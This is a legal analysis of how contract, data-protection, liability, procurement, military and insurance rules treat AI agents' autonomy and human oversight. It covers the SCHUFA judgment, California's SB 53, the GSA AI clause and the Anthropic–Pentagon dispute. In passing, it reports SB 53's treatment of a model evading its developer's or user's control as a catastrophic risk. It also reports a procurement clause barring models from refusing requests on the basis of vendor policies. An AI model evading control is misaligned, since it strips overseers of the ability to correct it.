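The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, describes a new Commonwealth text meant to make this and other recent UNCITRAL laws easier to adopt.

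The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a person. This definition depends on what the system can do, rather than on how someone uses it, as UETA's does. UNCITRAL included the word "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system. If the purchasing agent could complete an order alone, it is an automated system even when a clerk confirms every order.

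UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own. It used "action" instead of "decision" for the same reason. Article 5 prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a company uses an agent to place an order, the order would therefore normally count as the company's act, even if a software firm runs the agent as a service. Attribution does not settle who is liable, and the company may still have a claim against the software firm.

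Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, gives the user some protection from surprises. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the agent agrees to pay €90,000 for a €900 printer. The seller could hardly think that the company wanted this deal, so the company could probably refuse to pay. But if a clerk had seen the price and clicked "approve", the company would struggle to defend itself by showing that it could not have expected the purchase.

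### Decisions about people

Under EU data protection law, the absence of a human can make a decision unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The payment agent's transfers to other companies usually fall outside Article 22, because the article protects only natural persons.

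Article 22 allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a manager click "confirm" on each batch of applicants that a recruitment agent rejects.

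#### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

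The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it met the second condition. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score also had a significant effect. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

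The Court reasoned partly that if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by treating its score as mere preparation. The applicant would then have trouble finding out how the scoring worked, since SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank generally wouldn't know. The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender.

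The Court applied the test at the point when SCHUFA's software had produced a score and no human had yet been involved. It did not examine how carefully bank employees looked at loan applications. A later human step therefore does not protect the company that produces the score if lenders nearly always follow that score.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the effect of a human's confirmation depends on how people usually treat the machine's result. Suppose a vendor's agent scores job applicants and a manager confirms each rejection. Article 22 probably applies if the manager rejects nearly everyone with a low score, and probably doesn't if the manager reads the applications and often departs from the scores. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, though, because a careful manager might agree with an accurate system almost every time. The judgment gives no percentage at which a score becomes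 decisive. The responsible company could also differ. SCHUFA processed data for its own purposes, but if a vendor scores applicants only on an employer's instructions, the employer would normally be responsible.

The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An organisation therefore has to check in advance that its process complies. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

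#### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 still has its original wording, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, as part of a data and privacy package separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

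The change may not be adopted. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text under discussion among member states appeared to drop it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the GDPR changes as planned.

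### Catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the largest models. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

SB 53's general definition of an AI model closely resembles the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. It covers a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which again excludes very little. The absence of a human matters more in the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

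- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

Human oversight is therefore irrelevant when a model helps someone build a weapon, but it can determine whether a cyberattack meets the definition. SB 53 does not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight is relevant. On a literal reading, a criminal who closely directs an agent through a cyberattack is supervising it, so the attack would not meet this part of the definition, whatever damage it did. If the criminal kept clicking "continue" without reading anything, the attack probably would meet it.

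The comparison with human crimes is also difficult to apply. Theft normally requires intent, and SB 53 has no rule for deciding what a model intended. If the payment agent sends €480 to the wrong supplier by mistake, this presumably isn't theft, since it wouldn't be if a clerk did it. An agent that tricked a bank into releasing money would come closer to theft, but the loss would still have to exceed $1 billion in a single incident. The Act does not specify whether thousands of small thefts by copies of the same agent would count as one incident.

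Developers have to apply this definition before any harm occurs. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report to California's Office of Emergency Services on risks from using their models internally. A developer can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, but it has to predict how closely its customers will supervise the model.

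California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer of any size to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures even one person, so a developer may have to report an accident too small to count as a catastrophe. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, but the law doesn't require them to compensate victims.

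### Harm that a defendant blames on the AI

Another California law, AB 316 (2025), added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It applies when someone sues over harm that AI allegedly caused. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI in the same broad terms as SB 53 but does not define "autonomously". A court might not need a definition, because the argument fails however autonomous the system was.

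Under this rule, the defendant can't blame the AI's autonomy whether or not someone approved the harmful act, though the argument would make little sense if someone had. Approval may matter to the rest of the case, because AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose a clerk at the company approves a transfer and the payment agent sends the money to a fraudster. If the company sues the software firm that made the agent, the firm could argue that the clerk should have noticed the fraud and that the company is partly to blame.

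Under AB 316, a software firm cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. These arguments may be hard to separate, because for an unpredictable agent both would rely on much of the same evidence. A court could admit this evidence on foreseeability while refusing to treat the agent's independence as a defence in itself. The practical effect of AB 316 will depend on how strictly judges make that distinction.

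The law does not by itself make anyone liable, so the injured person must still prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence or a defective product. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law takes a similar approach to contracts and regulation. Under it, a party that breaks a rule can't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

### The effect of one approval click

The table compares the main provisions, including what happens if an operator adds an approval step to a system that previously ran alone.

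| Law | What fact? | Who tests it, and when? | What follows? | Effect of an approval click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, sections 2 and 14 | Use: whether software acts without an individual's review | A court, if the parties dispute a deal | The contract can be valid, and the software's act counts as its user's | Almost none; the order binds the user either way |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, where enacted | Capability: whether the system can act without necessary human review | A court, if the parties dispute a deal | The same, with an optional exception for unexpected actions | None on the definition, but it may cost the user the exception |
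| GDPR Article 22 | Conduct: whether a decision with significant effects was solely automated | The organisation in advance; a regulator or court later | A prohibition, with exceptions and safeguards | It can lift the prohibition, but only if the reviewer has real influence |
| SB 53, on cyberattacks and crimes | Predicted or actual conduct without meaningful oversight, plus the scale of harm | The developer before release and after an incident; the attorney general and courts later | Duties to assess, publish and report | It can take an event outside this part of the definition if the oversight is meaningful |
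| AB 316 | Whether the defendant developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm | A court, after the harm | The defendant cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence | None on the rule, though it may affect how the court divides the blame |

An approval step that helps an operator comply with one law might therefore weaken its position under another. Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to decide which consumers can buy on credit and to agree the terms. If an employee properly reviews each application, the retailer may avoid the prohibition in Article 22. But if the agent offers a sofa at a hundredth of its price and the employee approves the sale, the retailer will find it harder to argue that the price was unexpected.

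The operator's records could matter as much as the approval step. A log showing that an employee clicked "approve" would help prove that a person took part in the sale. To show that the review was meaningful, the retailer would also need to know what was on the employee's screen, how long the employee had to read it, and whether employees ever rejected the agent's proposals.

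## Procurement contracts, civil and military

Governments also set rules for AI agents through purchase contracts. A contract binds only its parties, but it can include duties that no statute imposes. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, issued a standard clause for contracts involving AI. Earlier that year, the Pentagon broke with the AI developer Anthropic over terms that ruled out certain uses of its models, including "fully autonomous weapons".

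### The definitions behind the GSA clause

GSA circulated an informal draft of clause 552.239-7001 in March 2026 and a revised draft in June, then issued the final text in the autumn. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), directed contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, to include the clause whenever they bought "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It did not define that phrase, and it defined "AI system" only by reference to section 7223(4) of the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI.

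Under section 7223(4), an AI system is any data system, software, application, tool or utility that works at least partly through machine learning or "other forms of artificial intelligence". The AI may be the whole product or a feature of something larger. Common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a word processor or a map navigation system, don't count. For the meaning of "artificial intelligence" itself, a contractor has to go back one more law, to section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. That section includes each of the following:

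- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
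- a system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting

Human oversight therefore appears in half of one of the five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one to count as AI. Suppose a federal agency buys the payment agent and has a clerk confirm every transfer. The vendor could argue that the agent works under significant human oversight, but it would still count as AI because it runs on a neural network. The March draft would cover the agent even without the 2019 wording, since section 7223(4) mentions machine learning directly. The oversight phrase could affect the result only for a program that uses no machine learning and meets none of the other alternatives. It is hard to think of such a program that an agency would buy under an AI contract.

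The White House budget office read the 2019 definition the same way. Its 2024 memorandum M-24-10, which a later memorandum replaced, explained that the definition covers systems with or without autonomy, and with or without human oversight. Another federal definition, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define, and does not use oversight as a criterion.

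### From AI systems to language models

GSA dropped the borrowed definition of "AI system" in its June draft, which it published for comment in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft covered only large language models, which it defined as generative models trained on vast, diverse datasets that enable natural-language responses to prompts (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). This definition depends on how a developer trained the model and what the model produces, and it no longer relies on the 2019 phrase about human oversight.

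The clause would now apply when an LLM processed government data, with exceptions for LLMs embedded in a common commercial product and for LLM functions "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. It would normally cover a chatbot that summarises invoices for a clerk who makes every payment, but it would not cover an old payment program that follows fixed rules and pays thousands of suppliers unsupervised.

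Contractors found the new boundaries unclear. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that the draft did not define "incidental". In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, asked whether "processed by" an LLM included data that other software cleans before the model receives it. It also expected contracting officers to add the clause as a precaution. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that the exception for common commercial products came from a law written before generative AI was widely available.

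The Business Software Alliance also wanted GSA to delete a broad definition of an "LLM AI system", which included the model and its prompts, knowledge bases, interfaces, guardrails, monitoring and workflows. The group feared that the definition would cover ordinary search software. But the breadth has some advantages for agents. Whether the payment agent can send €5,000 unchecked depends on its guardrails and workflow, which a definition limited to the model would leave out.

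GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) had noted in July that GSA might do this. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it sooner and can add it to existing contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, and that formal rulemaking had no date.

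The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause mentions agents by name. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, generative assistant, chatbot, "agentic system", LLM-enabled productivity tool or something similar. LLM functions must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into the model or come out of it. Wiley's list of new definitions does not include "agentic system", but this probably matters little because the other terms would cover an agent built on an LLM. The clause does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of an LLM.

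### What the contractor must do

The table sets out the main duties in the two drafts and the changes that Will and Wiley describe in the final clause.

| Duty | Drafts of March and June | Reported changes in the final clause | Does it depend on how independently the system acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | March: list all AI systems used within 30 days of the award. June: list LLMs used "or made available" and the companies behind them, by default within 120 days of starting work | None reported | No |
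| Data | The government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them; restricted human access; deletion at the end | Hosting, support, security and similar providers may have access where necessary | No |
| Incidents | Notify within 72 hours, send daily updates, keep logs for at least 90 days | None reported | No |
| Human oversight | March: give the government the means to oversee, intervene and trace; summarise intermediate steps | None reported | Only through a reference to "agentic processes" |
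| Changes | Give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, and seven days' notice after identifying one that weakens safeguards or performance | The seven-day notice remains | Indirectly |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Follow "unbiased AI principles", including truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | No |
| Breaches | June: report any known failure to comply within 72 hours | Report material violations within 72 hours | No |

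The oversight duty in the March draft comes closest to a rule about autonomy. A system that uses "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes" must summarise the steps between input and output, including the decision points, the reasons for sending a task to one model instead of another, and the sources consulted. This duty covers a chatbot that looks up one web page before answering as well as the payment agent. An agency that confirms every transfer would receive the same kind of summary as one that lets the agent act without confirmation.

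The March draft requires the contractor to provide the means of oversight but doesn't require the agency to use them. An agency could receive an approval screen and a full audit trail, then switch off the screen and never read the trail. By comparison, the EU AI Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to assign people to oversee it.

Contractors may also find it hard to provide such a trail. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to the June draft because companies that build on someone else's model can't force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA not to require the model's internal reasoning, and to accept whatever audit functions were commercially available. An agent's tool calls are easier to record than its reasoning, because they pass through software that the contractor usually controls. A log of the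 calls would at least show that the agent looked up a bank account and then paid it.

The seven-day notice could apply when an agent becomes more independent. Suppose the vendor's software update allows the payment agent to skip confirmation for invoices below $5,000. The update probably reduces the system's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", so the vendor would have to tell the agency. But if the agency raises the limit in its own settings, the vendor doesn't have to report it, because the vendor didn't make the change.

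The drafts take their definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. That definition covers threats to information and computer systems and breaches of the law or of security policy. An intruder taking over an AI payment agent would clearly count as an incident, but the agent misreading an invoice and using its valid permissions to pay the wrong supplier probably would not. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the June draft had no separate definition of an AI incident.

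The agency can stop using the system without proving that the agent acted alone or that anyone was at fault. The June draft allowed a suspension until the contractor had dealt with performance issues, and the final clause allows one "at any time". If the government terminates the contract for cause and claims the cost of decommissioning the system, the final clause caps the contractor's liability at 25% of the affected order.

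#### Keeping the contractor's staff out

To protect government data, the June draft required the contractor to automate "data ingestion, processing, and response generation without human content review" and to use technical controls that prevented its staff from viewing the data in normal operation. The March draft had allowed human access where it was strictly necessary, provided the contractor justified and logged it.

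The clause therefore treats human involvement differently depending on who employs the person. An agency official who reviews the payment agent's transfers is providing oversight, but a vendor's employee who does the same may be breaching the data rules. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement saw a contradiction for consultants, who must read a model's output to do their work, and asked whether the rule also prohibited human review for safety or quality. The question matters for agents because some vendors might want their own staff to check unusual actions before they take effect. Under the June draft, such a vendor would have been wise to get the contracting officer's written permission first.

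The definition of government data also affects who controls the record of an agent's conduct. Both drafts counted "any other output or action" the system produced as a data output, and gave the government ownership of all data outputs. The agency would therefore own the payment agent's transfers as data, along with the associated logs. Yet the June draft also required audit logs that tracked processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Read literally, this means the contractor's audit log could show that the agent acted but not what it did. The final clause excludes some technical system information from data outputs, which may ease the problem. But it also defines "Government Usage Context" as records that reveal how the government works, and a detailed log of an agent's actions might well reveal this.

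#### Who in the supply chain is responsible

The June draft divided suppliers into four roles. A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. The draft required the prime contractor, which signs with the government, to pass different duties to each. Contractors objected that they couldn't impose terms on large model developers, whose standard agreements are not negotiable.

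GSA removed these role definitions from the final clause. According to Wiley, the prime contractor must now pass the duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data for the product. It must also make its "best efforts" to vet them. This is simpler, but the June definitions usefully identified the integrator as the company that sets prompts and guardrails, and that company often decides how much an agent can do without asking.

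### The EU model clauses

European public buyers have their own voluntary model clauses. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, after updating it to match the EU AI Act. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems, so the choice depends mainly on the system's intended use, not on how autonomous it is. The clauses cover matters specific to AI, such as risk management, data, documentation, logging and human oversight. Payment, liability and most other commercial terms belong in the main contract.

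The most useful difference between the model clauses and GSA's is that the model clauses let the parties list specific oversight measures in an annex. A city that buys the payment agent could require an official to confirm every payment above €500. The supplier would then have to deliver an agent with this step approval, which the Act rarely requires.

An annex also describes the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, the provider states this purpose in its own materials, but in a contract the buyer can negotiate the description. If the supplier later claims that the agent was not meant to handle tax refunds, the city can point to the annex.

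### Autonomous weapons in US military policy

The Business Software Alliance notes that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys much of its commercial software through GSA's contracts. The GSA clause may therefore apply to an assistant that drafts emails for army officers. For weapons, the department's definition does depend on what a machine can do alone.

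The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which can fire without any action by that person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship, and autonomous if the missile found and chose it.

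The directive's wording defines autonomy by capability, so a weapon that can select and engage targets alone is autonomous even during an exercise in which an operator approves every shot. The department applies this test while it is developing the weapon.

Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal or prohibit the military from buying it. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive has no separate category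 for "fully autonomous" weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, but excluded their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove these limits and reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

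Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which he described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Using the models this way, he said, would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

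Earlier on 26 February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over those decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could rule out such weapons than about whether to build them now.

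On 27 February, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order and the designation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different procurement law. As of that April, civil agencies could use Claude again, but Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were provisional, and neither depended on the meaning of "fully autonomous".

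#### The wording OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline passed, and published some of the wording afterward. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", but provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". It cites Directive 3000.09 for the requirement to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

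The limit in OpenAI's agreement applies only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but allows weapons that select their own targets, so it is unclear how often policy requires human control. Read narrowly, the term prohibits only what the government had already prohibited itself from doing. OpenAI maintained that the agreement fixed the standards as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen them. The agreement cites the directive by date, which supports this view, but it gives no date for the phrase "law, regulation or policy".

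OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which a cloud service could not provide. This protection may be stronger than the written term, since the Pentagon can't run a model on a weapon without a copy to install. But it doesn't obviously prevent a cloud model from choosing targets and sending them to a weapon over a data link.

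### A limit to the seller, a veto to the buyer

Sellers often restrict how customers use their products. A crane manufacturer states a maximum load because it has tested the crane and knows when it fails. Anthropic presented its term in much the same way. It had evidence about how its models behave, judged them unfit for one use, and declined to supply them for it. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and noted that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

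A manufacturer can't stop a crane's lift after delivery, but a company that hosts an AI model may be able to cut off access, and the model itself may refuse an instruction. A disagreement over the meaning of "fully autonomous" could therefore leave the military without a tool it was relying on. The Pentagon could read those words as a requirement to get a supplier's consent during an operation.

The phrase "fully autonomous" leaves plenty of room for Anthropic and the Pentagon to disagree. For example, an AI system might shoot down drones approaching a base while an operator watches and can stop it, but doesn't confirm each shot. Directive 3000.09 classes this as an autonomous weapon, and may exempt it from senior review. By Amodei's description it is probably not fully autonomous, because a person is still involved. But if 40 drones arrived within a minute, too fast for the operator to judge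 any of them, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the operator's role had become a formality. The Pentagon could reply that the operator had the power to intervene throughout.

Anthropic also had reason to distrust the alternative, "all lawful purposes". Under that standard, the buyer initially decides what is lawful and can rewrite its own directive, which offers little protection to a supplier worried that the buyer's policy might change. The Pentagon could argue that elected officials and military commanders, not company executives, answer for the use of force. Both arguments concern who should apply the test, so a more precise definition of "fully autonomous" would have resolved only part of the dispute.

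GSA's March draft would have brought a similar demand into civil contracts. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause also overrode conflicting vendor terms. In its June draft, GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, which Letson and colleagues call "a notable retreat". GSA kept the ban on refusals but specified that a vendor would not have to retrain its model to comply.

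### The UN decision to draft rules

International law may eventually provide a definition that neither a supplier nor a defence ministry controls. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (*The Science Diplomat*, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text.

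The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the US joined a binding treaty that prohibited weapons without a specified degree of human control, a contract that permits all lawful uses would no longer permit using a model in such a weapon. A non-binding text would not change what is lawful, though a supplier could still ask the Pentagon to write the text's definition into their contract.

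## Insurance wordings

The parties to an insurance contract rarely argue about its definitions until there has been a loss. Since 2025 insurers have been writing AI into these definitions, mostly to exclude it from coverage. The exclusions usually depend on the kind of technology involved, while cyber policies often depend on whether someone gained access to a computer without permission. Few of the published wordings depend on whether a system acted alone.

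### How a policy works

The insuring agreement sets out the losses the insurer will pay for. Definitions give the policy's key terms their meaning, and exclusions remove some losses that the insuring agreement would otherwise cover. An endorsement is an attachment that can change any of these parts. In a dispute, the policyholder generally must show that the loss fits the insuring agreement, and the insurer must then show that an exclusion applies.

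Suppose a property manager in the US uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to run a building's heating. The agent opens the wrong valve and floods the shop below, and the shopkeeper sues. The manager has commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, a standard business policy that covers liability for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The flood caused property damage, which the insuring agreement covers, so the insurer has to pay however independently the agent acted, unless an exclusion applies.

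Cover for AI losses is "silent" when a policy neither expressly insures nor excludes them. Affirmative cover expressly insures them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, so insurers have not priced it. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the share may exceed 90%. Rosanes also reports the criticism that the company behind the study, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for agents and would profit from demand for specialist cover.

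*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that when insurance policies don't mention AI, which one pays usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology. If an AI recruitment agent rejects older applicants, their discrimination claims would probably fall under employment practices insurance. If the same agent leaks their CVs, the employer would look to its cyber policy. Fenwick also warns that insurers can reduce cover by changing a definition or the insuring agreement, so a policy with no explicit AI exclusion may still cover less than it did the year before.

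#### The reach of "arising out of"

Most AI exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" AI. US courts have often read this phrase to require only some causal connection, so the AI need not be the main or final cause. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that one widely available exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If the heating agent opened the right valve but a plumber had left a pipe unsealed, the insurer could still argue that the flood arose out of the AI.

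Other exclusions are broader. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one that bars coverage for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. An insurer might try to apply it even if the manager had only asked a chatbot to draft the plumber's instructions.

Policyholders can argue against a broad reading of an AI exclusion. Courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to draft them clearly, according to the law firm Jones Day in *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026). The firm advises businesses to negotiate for narrower wording than "arising out of" and for exceptions where the use of AI was incidental.

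### The ISO exclusions

Much of the US market uses standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. It has no connection with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 22989. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a CGL policy.
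- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work, such as one that the maker of the heating agent might buy.

All three wordings define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code (reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

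The definition depends on whether a system can create content. It does not mention acting, using tools or working without a human. Yet the exclusion applies to damage arising out of the system itself, whether or not its content caused the harm. The heating agent's language model can write text and code, so it meets the definition. On a literal reading, CG 40 47 excludes the flood damage, even though the agent wrote nothing that misled or offended anyone.

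The property manager could argue that an exclusion defined by content should apply only to harmful content, such as a defamatory article or dangerous advice. For this agent, the argument has a weakness because the command that opened the valve was text from the language model, which makes it a "response" and perhaps code. The argument would work better for a heating controller that was trained on data but only selects temperatures. Even then, the insurer could say that a temperature setting is a response to the sensor readings.

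A controller that follows fixed rules is outside the definition because it does not learn from data. Two buildings could therefore suffer identical floods, and the insurer might pay only for the one with the older, fixed-rule controller. An employee's approval of the valve command would not change whether the software meets the definition. The approval might help the manager argue that the flood arose out of the employee's mistake, but "arising out of" allows more than one cause.

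The manager would keep cover for the flood under CG 40 48, because that form does not exclude property damage. None of the forms would affect cover for the payment agent's €480 error, because a CGL policy does not cover a company's purely financial losses.

Joseph Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Gale (2025, *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*) that the company limited the exclusions to generative AI because businesses have used other AI for decades and insurers said generative AI presents unique risks. Gale found no close match for Verisk's definition elsewhere, although Verisk described it in its filing as generally based on definitions from government sources and state insurance regulators.

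### Adoption of the exclusions

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the ISO exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. There was still no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions.

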